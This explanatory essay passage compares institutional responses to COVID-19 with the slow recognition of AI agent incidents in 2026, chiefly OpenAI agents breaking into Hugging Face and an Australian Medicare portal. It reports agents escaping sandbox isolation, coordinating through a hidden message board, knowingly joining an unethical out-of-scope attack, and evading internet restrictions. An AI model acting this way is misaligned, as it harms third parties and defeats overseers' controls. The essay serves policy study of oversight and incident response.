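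### Can precaution justify anything?

If officials may act on any threat they can imagine, they can justify almost any measure by imagining a large enough loss. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing £10 trillion would justify spending £1 billion to prevent it. People could also invoke precaution either to defend a lockdown, because they worry about the virus, or to forbid one, because they worry about children's education.

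In *Mask mandates in light of DANMASK-19*, Matthews (2021) argues that masks deserved the same scrutiny as hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that the public demanded as a treatment for COVID-19. Leading US scientists insisted on waiting for randomised trials of the drug, which found that it did not help and could do harm.

The decision rule partly addresses this, because it includes both the harm a measure might do and the harm it might prevent. Hydroxychloroquine had known side effects, and hospitals could test it quickly on patients they were already treating. Masks were much less likely to injure anyone, and their benefit to other people was much harder to measure. Waiting for evidence was therefore a better choice for the drug than for masks.

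By the same reasoning, compulsory measures need stronger evidence than voluntary ones. *Effects of Face Mask Mandates on COVID-19 Transmission in 51 Countries* found no significant effect of voluntary recommendations on transmission. That analysis covered only ten countries and could easily have missed a modest effect, but a government might still conclude that it has to make masks compulsory. It would then have to weigh the burden of enforcement and the loss of personal freedom, so "little to lose" would no longer be a sufficient argument. Long lockdowns need even stronger evidence, because children cannot get back the months of school they miss.

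Very small probabilities of enormous losses remain a problem. Officials can guard against overspending on them by asking what it would cost to treat every equally plausible threat the same way. If there were 1,000 threats like the one above, this would cost £1 trillion. Officials can also require each precaution to have an end date and a test of whether it works, so that a mistaken one does not become permanent.

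## Does the comparison hold for AI agents?

The comparison between COVID-19 and AI holds better for the institutions than for the threats. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. It has little in common with a virus. But the people who oversee agents, like the institutions that responded to COVID-19, look for visible signs of trouble, sort incidents into categories that suited earlier cases, and rely on inherited practices. Writers on AI risk have compared the two threats since 2020, but most had future systems in mind, so some of the closest parallels with agents are inferences that none of them drew.

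### Krakovna's argument

In forecasts of AI, "takeoff" is the period in which the technology goes from useful to world-changing. A slow takeoff lasts years, which leaves time to learn from weaker systems. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined it as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), whereas the world economy normally grows by about 3%.

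Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argued in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) that most of the world's institutions missed chances during COVID-19 to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a serious problem. Many people think a slow AI takeoff would be safer because it would give institutions the same chances. Institutions had learned from SARS but did not apply the lessons to a virus that spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most did not use it to buy protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, people were calling the virus "just like the flu", so anyone who acted in time risked seeming to overreact.

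Krakovna expected the same with AI. There might be no consensus about the danger of general AI (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) until it arrived. Unless institutions had improved by then, she did not think a slow takeoff would clearly be much safer than a fast one.

Her account of SARS needs some correction. She lists higher virulence among the ways COVID-19 differed from earlier epidemics, but SARS killed a much larger share of the people it infected. Taiwan's quarantine powers and routines from the SARS years also proved useful in 2020. Experience with weaker AI systems might likewise help if it gives institutions the means to investigate and stop a system, even when their beliefs about how AI fails are wrong.

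After the omicron variant appeared in late 2021, Krakovna added a note to her post. She had found more failures, such as British and Canadian travel bans that began when omicron was already spreading locally. But she believed governments had generally responded faster to omicron than to the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions could improve with practice. She limited this hope to warning signs like those institutions had seen before. The naivety account predicts the same limit, which means small AI disasters would mostly prepare institutions for more disasters of the same kind.

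### Shah, Barnett and Dai reply

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, agreed that the response to COVID-19 had been worse than it could have been, but he saw three important differences from a slow takeoff:

1. The pandemic caused many problems that institutions had no experience with, such as disrupted supply chains. The effects of misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions) would change greatly as systems grew more powerful, but Shah expected the underlying causes to stay much the same.
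2. Most institutions acted within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March. This was too slow for COVID-19 but would be fast enough in a slow takeoff, where they would have years to decide. He added that without an obvious crisis, they might never switch to making quick decisions.
3. Developers can learn from failures in weak systems and avoid building the same faults into powerful ones. Governments can make pandemics less likely but cannot prevent them altogether.

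A commenter called Raemon objected to the first point, arguing that some countries had done well with the information available in early 2020, so a lack of knowledge could not explain why others did badly. Shah conceded that institutions had failed even at known problems and that his first point therefore did not explain away the failure, but he kept the other two points.

Krakovna replied that people can also help prevent pandemics by reducing contact with wild animals and improving laboratory safety. Shah answered that the fair comparison would then be with efforts to prevent pandemics before anyone knew about COVID-19, and he was unsure how inadequate those had been.

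Shah's third point is his strongest, but it depends on developers noticing when weak systems fail and understanding why. His second point assumes that institutions would act in the years available, but they may not. The UK went nine years without updating its influenza strategy.

Matthew Barnett, another commenter, thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff because the virus had seemed irrelevant until early 2020 and then appeared suddenly. In a slow takeoff, he thought, AI would improve gradually all over the world, and its direct effects would be as obvious to people as those of cars. A third commenter disagreed because swine flu, bird flu and Ebola were warnings of a pandemic.

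Krakovna accepted part of Barnett's objection and said she was not very confident in the analogy. She suggested that the response during 2020 was most relevant to a takeoff lasting months, and the lack of preparation before 2020 to one lasting years. This seems right, so the best evidence about a slow takeoff comes from the unread warnings and unfinished exercises of the 2010s. She also doubted that visible effects would lead to agreement about the danger. If every home had a robot, some people would worry more about AI and others would take their own harmless robot as proof that the worry was overblown.

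Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, was more pessimistic than Krakovna. He expected AI risk to become a partisan issue, and thought dangerous AI would easily find human allies who would obstruct an effective response. Making institutions competent enough would then require large reforms of democratic politics. Many people already work on such reforms, so he assumed any easy ones would have happened by now.

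### Can a late reaction be enough?

Sammy Martin gave a more hopeful reading in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (2020), where an X-risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. He agreed that governments had planned badly, but pointed out that he and many other pessimists had also been wrong, because they had not expected Western countries to impose lockdowns or the public to obey them. By June, lockdowns had brought R down to between 0.6 and 0.8 in much of Europe, and people had begun staying at home even where governments did not order it.

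Martin concluded that people and governments react strongly to immediate danger, even if they have ignored earlier warnings. He thought the same late reaction would have stopped a virus with an R0 of 1.5 to 2, but not one with an R0 of 8. The figures for England support him. Voluntary measures and lockdown there reduced R from 2.8 to 0.68, about 24% of its original value. The same proportional reduction would have brought an R0 of 2 down to about 0.5, but an R0 of 8 only to about 1.9.

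In Martin's scenario for AI, people ignore safety researchers and several small disasters over a couple of years, then suddenly panic and ban further development, either just before the crisis or just too late. He also thought the reaction might be weaker for AI, because people have historical memories of disease and a natural disgust at it, but have neither for a rogue computer system.

One commenter thought isolation was so popular because it protected the people who isolated as well as everyone else. An AI company that stops work while racing its competitors gets much less protection. A later commenter added that researchers could keep finding more efficient methods during a ban on larger systems, so the ban might work for only a few years.

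*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a forum post that considers the whole pandemic, predicts a middling outcome for AI because crises usually end somewhere between the best and worst outcomes. A reply pointed out that if most of the possible outcomes are catastrophic, the middling one is too.

### Would a warning shot lead to better rules?

AI researchers use the term "warning shot" for a harmful incident that could prompt action before a worse one. In 2022 Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that COVID-19 had tested how governments respond to warning shots and that they had failed. He had hoped for a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. He thought only a handful of researchers had much interest in continuing that work, whereas the economic incentives to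 develop AI are enormous. If governments would not agree on the easier ban after a pandemic, he saw little reason to expect them to agree on AI.

Critics thought Soares was generalising from one case, since governments had acted sensibly on the millennium computer bug, on securing former Soviet nuclear weapons and on tracking asteroids. His defenders replied that AI would be harder than any of these. Soares had some sympathy with the idea that advisers who understood the danger would have more influence once they were more senior, but he doubted that it would make much difference. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered US agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready, a step far short of a worldwide ban.

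Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, that rapid progress on global AI governance may be possible only after a crisis. They compare COVID-19 with two crises that they think led to better rules. In the financial crisis of 2007–2008, all the major economies suffered at once, officials understood how the panic spread, and central banks already had the power to act. New international banking rules followed. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and disrupted British hospitals, led to stronger national cyber authorities but few international rules.

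Wilkinson and colleagues call COVID-19 the "failure mode" that governments must avoid with AI. Countries disputed the virus's origin and blamed one another, expertise became politicised, and WHO could not enforce anything. The World Health Assembly has since adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but important parts are missing or non-binding. The paper recommends drafting treaties before an AI crisis, giving public AI safety institutes formal powers to respond, and preparing ways to shut models down.

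Three crises are too few to establish a pattern, and the paper judges them largely by whether new rules followed. Still, its conditions are useful for thinking about agents. An incident that harms one company while its rivals keep operating would resemble COVID-19 more than the financial crisis, because everyone else could blame the company and change nothing.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds a related gap inside AI companies, whose safety policies concentrate on prevention and implicitly assume that it will work. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in particular scenarios. The proposal is based partly on the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report certain health threats within a fixed time. But those regulations were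 already in force when WHO had to learn of the Wuhan outbreak from a public statement, and a duty to report achieves little if people are afraid to report bad news.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think existing institutions can manage most AI risks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that organisations adopt technology step by step, and that an AI system has to perform reliably in less critical settings before anyone trusts it with important decisions. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, people would stop using it long before it could gain enough power to take over the world.

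They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that further research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements ruled it out. In early January 2020, the spread of the new coronavirus between people was a speculative risk in this sense. Further observation settled the question, but the virus kept spreading in the meantime, so it is not necessarily safe to wait just because a risk is speculative.

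Narayanan and Kapoor have less confidence in institutions than the name "normal technology" suggests. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that they do not expect AI's effects to be predictable and that institutions will have to "react nimbly" to surprises. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they admit that the US government is "not great at normal policymaking" and has done little to build resilience.

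COVID-19 therefore both supports and weakens their case. Taiwan and South Korea benefited from capabilities that work against many threats, which is the idea behind resilience. But many Western governments did not react nimbly in 2020, even though disease control is one of their oldest responsibilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly concludes that the history of aviation, nuclear energy and medicine shows that institutions can adapt, but not that they will adapt well enough in a particular case. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects more directly that gradual early effects do not make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

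Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose most restrictions based on harms that have not yet happened. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, draw the opposite lesson from the pandemic. Lockdowns and border closures work best before a virus has spread widely, so they are easiest to justify when officials know least. Kolt and colleagues think the same could apply to AI systems that spread quickly and cause cascading failures. This argument is strongest for irreversible actions, such as publishing a model for anyone to download, and weaker for an agent that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer can still stop it later.

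Narayanan and Kapoor warn that restrictions can also take useful tools away from defenders. During an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face could not use leading American models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The US government had required companies to limit the American models' cybersecurity abilities.

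### The comparison, point by point

The table shows which parallels come from published work and which are inferences from the history of the pandemic.

| COVID-19 | AI agents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons from SARS did not fit a virus that spread silently | Lessons from weak systems may not fit stronger ones | Krakovna |
| Restrictions worked best before officials had full information | Regulators may have to act before harm is visible | Kolt and colleagues |
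| Countries failed to coordinate against a virus that crossed borders | Incidents on connected networks will also cross borders | Wilkinson and colleagues |
| Symptom checks missed people who felt well | Tests miss agents that misbehave only later | Inference |
| Case definitions assumed travel | Incident categories assume a human attacker | Mengesha on unclear categories; the human attacker is an inference |
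| Hospitals relied on the droplet doctrine | Companies rely on security practices developed against people | Inference |

**Symptom checks and behavioural tests.** Developers test agents largely by giving them tasks and watching what they do. Like a temperature check at an airport, this finds only what shows at the time. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one run out of every 10,000. A test of 1,000 runs has a chance of only

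1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10, or 10%,

of catching it. If customers then run the agent a million times a day, it will cause harm about 100 times daily. Extending the test to 30,000 runs would raise the chance of catching the problem to 95%.

More test runs do not help if the agent behaves well whenever it can tell it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have observed some deception in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings. If this examination works, it would be like a laboratory test that finds the virus in someone who feels well. Until it works reliably, developers can limit what every agent can access, whether or not it has misbehaved, just as Taiwan quarantined travellers who felt well.

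The epidemic mathematics does not carry over to agents. Nobody has a figure for agents comparable to θ, the share of transmission that occurs before or without symptoms. Harm from one agent also does not normally create more harmful agents, so R and its threshold at 1 have no equivalent unless agents begin to copy themselves or recruit others.

Mengesha argues that harms from AI often lack the clear boundaries of a nuclear accident or a disease outbreak. For example, a cyberattack might disable safety systems in a biology laboratory, or a model might partly escape its developer's control without doing anything further. He may overstate the contrast, since in early 2020 doctors could not agree on who counted as asymptomatic. Kolt and colleagues identify a similar problem in the EU's AI Act. The Act lets officials change its list of high-risk uses, but it is unclear what information would lead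 them to do so.

People investigating a computer break-in usually look for a person or group with a motive. An AI agent that breaks in while pursuing an assigned task does not fit that description, much as a COVID-19 patient infected by a neighbour did not fit a case definition based on travel. Hugging Face reported the July attack to the FBI without knowing "who, or what" was behind it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

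Mistaking an AI agent for a human attacker may do less damage than the travel rule did. A company that thinks a human has broken in will still change its passwords and repair the fault, and these measures work against agents too. But it will not know to call the agent's developer, who could stop the attack at its source. Official counts would also miss incidents that investigators wrongly attributed to people or never noticed. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises the question of how often such incidents have happened without anyone knowing. The small number of known cases cannot show this, for the same reason that the CDC's early case count could not show how far the virus had spread.

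Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case for existing security methods. Email filters and browser protections developed over decades of attacks by people, and they can block a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. There is also better evidence for these methods than there was for the droplet doctrine, because real attackers test them every day.

But some security practices do depend on the attacker being human. People get tired, cost money to employ and fear arrest, so a company can leave a minor weakness unrepaired if exploiting it would take an intruder weeks of dull work. An agent doesn't get tired or fear arrest, though its computing costs money. Companies could keep relying on such practices after they are no longer adequate, as happened with the droplet doctrine, because the practices would still work against most attackers. Isolating a system from the internet is another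 standard precaution, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models got around controls meant to do this.

### Where the likeness fails

Unlike SARS-CoV-2, most of the leading AI agents can be switched off, because they run on computers that their makers control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not copy themselves elsewhere and kept running on OpenAI's own machines, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026). OpenAI could therefore stop them once it knew what they were doing. Makers do not have this control over models that anyone can download, which Kapoor and Narayanan estimate are only months behind the best closed ones.

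Agents also leave much better evidence. Investigators of the Munich cluster had to rely on people's memories and a mutation in the virus. An agent's commands and messages can be stored word for word, so investigators may be able to work out within days what it did and in what order. But somebody has to read the logs, and the developer usually owns them. Wilkinson and colleagues note that private companies hold most of the relevant data on AI's capabilities and failures. An outside agency could depend on a company's candour as much as WHO depended on China's.

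Unlike the virus, AI agents earn money for companies and are useful to customers. Lockdowns were expensive, but a regulator who restricts agents will also face opposition from people who benefit from the threat itself. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* makes this point about advanced AI in general, and predicts that people will not give it up even after a disaster that kills millions.

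The last difference also makes agents harder to control. A virus changes through random mutation and selection, so it cannot look for a way around a particular obstacle. An agent can try one route, read the error message and try another within seconds. In April, health officials could still rely on most of what they had learned in February about how SARS-CoV-2 spread. But a developer who blocks one route has to test the agent again, because the block may change what the agent does next.

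## How quickly have institutions recognised what AI agents did in 2026?

Recognition lag is the time a responsible institution takes to identify what happened. In July 2026 OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. It took up to eight weeks to discover that another agent had broken into an Australian government website, and the Australian government did not know until OpenAI told it a month later. In November a US cabinet secretary made the opposite mistake by suggesting that AI might have caused a series of ordinary technical failures.

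The table gives the main dates. The Medicare portal dates are in Australian time, so accounts that use universal time put that intrusion on 18 June.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal | Anthropic's three cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 19 June | From April |
| Detection | Hugging Face, 11–13 July; OpenAI, 19 July | OpenAI, by 12 August | By 30 July |
| Attribution | 20 July | By 12 August | By 30 July |
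| Disclosure | The attack, 16 July; OpenAI's role, 21 July | To the government, 10 September; to the public, 24 September | 30 July |
| Response | OpenAI stops the test, 19–20 July | Government begins checking the portal, 14 September, then sets up a taskforce | Anthropic pauses some cyber testing and training |

### Nine days to identify an attacker

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems on Saturday 11 July, during a test of their hacking ability, and the attack continued until 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection on 11 July.

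Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions within hours. By 16 July it knew that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack, but not which model the agent used or who was running it.

OpenAI had the missing evidence without realising it. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in the company's own systems, but they did not connect it to the break-in. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They warned Hugging Face, which had been investigating the same incident and had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack.

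About nine days also passed between Wuhan's urgent notices to hospitals on 30 December 2019 and WHO's report that the cause was a new coronavirus. The early outbreak in China doubled roughly every four days, so it could double only two or three times in that period. The agents moved much faster, going from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrative access across several parts in under 13 hours. Hugging Face could still stop the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were.

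The nine-day figure also leaves out what OpenAI's staff had seen before the attack. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring alert led responders to the message board, and they advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of the software service that hosted the message board. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. The lag was 23 days if counted from the June alert.

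OpenAI (2026) mentioned none of these earlier signs when it first admitted its role on 21 July. It conceded in the later technical report that some of them could have led to an earlier response. It is hard to judge how serious a mistake the June decision was without knowing how many similar alerts staff had correctly dismissed.

Outside investigators have confirmed when the attack happened better than when it was recognised. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by staff of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. Its account matches OpenAI's log on the main steps, including the first leak of data from Hugging Face early on 11 July and the first commands on the company's servers that afternoon. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI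 Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), begins on 9 July because it includes preparations on another company's systems.

But OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the investigators' remit. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators said no important redaction went undisclosed. The dates of 19 and 20 July therefore depend mainly on OpenAI's own account.

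### Twelve weeks to tell the Australian government

The Medicare portal publishes statistics from Australia's public health insurance scheme. During an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent found a way in, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government's own systems did not detect the breach.

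OpenAI found the intrusion only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review past agent activity. Government emails and text messages released in November show that the news then travelled slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, at an address used for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message the following afternoon. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the message nine days after OpenAI sent it.

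From the intrusion to the public announcement took 97 days, which divide as follows:

- up to 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident
- at least 29 more before it told the government
- 14 more before the government told the public.

Ignorance can explain only the first part. OpenAI attributed the second to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking the facts justifies delaying a detailed report, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning in the meantime. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also objected to the use of a public mailbox.

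The delay did little damage here. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". But a report of an intrusion into a hospital's systems could have gone to the same mailbox.

### Why the known cases cannot give a rate

Other companies have reported intrusions too. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced the breaches on 30 July and that they happened in misconfigured tests dating back to April. The earliest intrusions took three to four months to become public. Meta also said one of its models had hacked a real system during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

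Averaging these lags, or dividing the number of intrusions by the number of agents in use, would not tell us much. Companies found several of these cases by searching old records, so the cluster of disclosures after July partly reflects when they started looking. OpenAI said on 28 July that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face attack. About two weeks later it had recorded another case, the Medicare intrusion, which was less severe, so the statement may have been correct.

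Slow cases are also missing from any early average. Suppose agents break into 20 systems over a summer, and companies identify half the intrusions within ten days and the rest only after a year (invented figures). In December, the ten known cases would have an average lag of ten days. The true average would be

(10 + 365) / 2 ≈ 188 days.

The number of agents doesn't help either. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs, so even a hundred intrusions would look very rare. But that figure would count only the intrusions the review found, and most of the runs may have given the agents no chance to break into anything. A company that never searches its records will report no incidents, and may look safer than one that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds.

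### What each institution thought it was seeing

OpenAI's responders connected the June alert to a hacking test, where suspicious network activity is normal. That made the alert easy to dismiss, much as a cough was in the middle of the influenza season. In early July they recognised a serious compromise but treated it as a software flaw, blocking the vulnerable functions and telling the supplier. This was sound practice, but it did not address agents that would keep looking for other routes and share what they found.

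This only partly resembles the second level of naivety, a wrong response to a recognised threat, because some people at OpenAI had known about the message board since May. The leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance in early July, so part of the failure was in internal communication.

Hugging Face came closer to the truth. It recognised within days that the intruder was an AI agent, and said the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. But it assumed that an outsider had aimed the agent at it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) likewise described a shift from AI-assisted to AI-led hacking. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, gave the Wall Street Journal a detail that fitted poorly with an outside attacker: the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets rather than anything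 a human attacker could sell. Hugging Face had taken its category from a forecast rather than a past case, but the category misled it in a similar way, because the forecast included a malicious person behind the agent.

In Australia, OpenAI used the term "security vulnerability" in its email, and Services Australia began checking whether the vulnerability was real. OpenAI also wrote that a model had already read files on the server and created one there, but staff who received the email through a mailbox for tips could easily have taken it for a warning about a weakness that someone might later exploit.

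OpenAI now accepts that agents' behaviour does not always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident. It says that recognising such behaviour can take several specialist teams. Recognising airborne transmission of COVID-19 also took several specialist teams.

### Were the agents "rogue"?

Some security experts think the incidents were ordinary failures described in dramatic terms. Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026) quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, who said the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". He called the security of OpenAI's sandboxes, the isolated environments where it tests agents, "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the Hugging Face attack negligence, and Jake Williams,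 another security specialist, called it a control failure. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues more mildly that the speed and independence of the attacker were new, but that isolating systems and protecting credentials are old lessons.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, disagreed. In a personal post for Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last. The joint investigation's findings partly support her view. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the agents had recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined it anyway.

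The two descriptions are largely compatible. Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, and training helps explain why they tried. Axios reports that OpenAI found it had sometimes rewarded models for succeeding by unintended methods, so Misra may be right that the agents did what their training had taught them. But nobody at OpenAI wanted that behaviour, so the agents were still misaligned. Calling them "rogue" adds little and may suggest that they had aims unrelated to their assigned tasks, but there is no good evidence of such aims here.

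A weak sandbox is a weaker explanation for the Medicare case, because that agent's task was to find information on the internet. This intrusion could have happened even if OpenAI had isolated its hacking tests perfectly. The portal was old and weakly protected, so Australia was also partly responsible.

Whether anyone lost control of the agents depends on what "control" means. OpenAI could still shut them down. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on technological risks, worries that an agent could find computers elsewhere and keep running. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks this is unrealistic for now because the best models need huge data centres.

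### The Morris worm and February 2020

Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, called the Hugging Face attack the most consequential hack since the Morris worm. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the worm in November 1988 as a self-copying program intended to measure the internet. A mistake in the code made it spread out of control, and within hours it reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network.

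The comparison is apt in that both attacks grew out of experiments and neither experimenter intended the harm, but people recognised the worm much faster. The Foundation for American Innovation, which makes the comparison to argue that such accidents can be useful, says machines began to fail at about 11.28 pm and a scientist at Berkeley was warning of an attack three hours later. The worm made computers unusable, whereas OpenAI's agents left Hugging Face and the Medicare portal working, and incidents without visible disruption are likely to take longer to notice.

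Building institutions after the worm took much longer than recognising it. The US government's computer security centre held a review within days, and the Computer Emergency Response Team, a group to coordinate responses to attacks, was announced five weeks later. It began with four part-time workers. International cooperation between such teams took another 15 years or so to develop, partly because people had to learn to trust strangers with information about their own failures.

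In September 2026, the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman compared AI with COVID-19. He opened his column with a remark President Trump made about the virus on 10 February 2020, about a month before the United States began to shut down. He argued that 11 September and COVID-19 were both failures of imagination, and that AI could be the next. He wrote that he would rather raise a false alarm than fall victim to a real threat.

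The example does not fit Friedman's argument well. Trump had privately told Bob Woodward three days earlier how deadly the virus was, so he did not fail to imagine the threat. Friedman also cites reporting that Trump dismisses fears about AI because he worries that a slowdown in the industry could crash the market. If so, the situation resembles February 2020 because leaders are reluctant to accept the consequences of acting, and more vivid warnings may not change that.

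### The opposite error

In mid-November 2026, several large American systems failed within days of one another. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) lists a Microsoft outage on 12 November, a nationwide halt to flight departures on 13 November, and problems at United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. That evening, Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, told Fox News he was 98% certain the country was not under cyberattack.

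Mullin then said that a technology expert, whom he did not name, had suggested that "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, was writing and repairing code too quickly for older systems to cope. He said this "kind of makes sense". Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) points out that he identified no AI program and offered no technical evidence.

Two days later Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes, according to KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software fault. Investigators looking into the flight stoppage focused on a new router at a radio facility in Arkansas, which had overloaded a government communications system.

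In December L3Harris, the contractor that installed the router, blamed the stoppage on an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent cable upgrade, according to The Daily Beast's *New Theory Emerges After Flight Disaster Goon’s Outage Chaos*. L3Harris has an interest in that explanation. The company that owns the router's manufacturer had said in November that its equipment was working as configured, and neither company's account involves AI.

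Mullin had an explanation ready because of the summer's incidents, just as officials in early 2020 had SARS in mind. Acting on his theory could have done harm, because engineers looking for an AI program might have left the faulty connection in place. The theory was also simple to test, since anyone who blames AI for an outage should be able to name the program and show what it changed. OpenAI and Hugging Face could identify the attackers in July because they had logs and matching credentials.

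### What changed afterward

On 25 July, OpenAI halted all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. It also began drafting severity levels at which staff must escalate an incident. The triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised cooperation between agents, and the signs seen in May and June would have met both. The plan also covers who may stop a test, which matters because in June the staff on call had advised against stopping one.

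Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training evaded internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models. The announcement came within five days of the incident, much faster than in June, though by September the company was looking for this kind of behaviour. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

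Outside scrutiny has grown, mostly at the invitation of developers. METR wants independent researchers to investigate what causes serious misbehaviour by agents, including whether training encouraged it, and whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that a full investigation could take months but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. In September, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

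On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). A company that breaks it faces no legal penalty, so the accord's effect on how quickly institutions recognise what AI agents have done will depend on how much the auditors may see and whether they may publish it.

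Official inquiries have more power to demand evidence. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. In Australia, a government taskforce is examining whether the Medicare intrusion broke the law and whether existing procedures suit incidents involving AI. It will also examine why the government's systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The case has strengthened the government's argument for introducing AI safety legislation in 2027.
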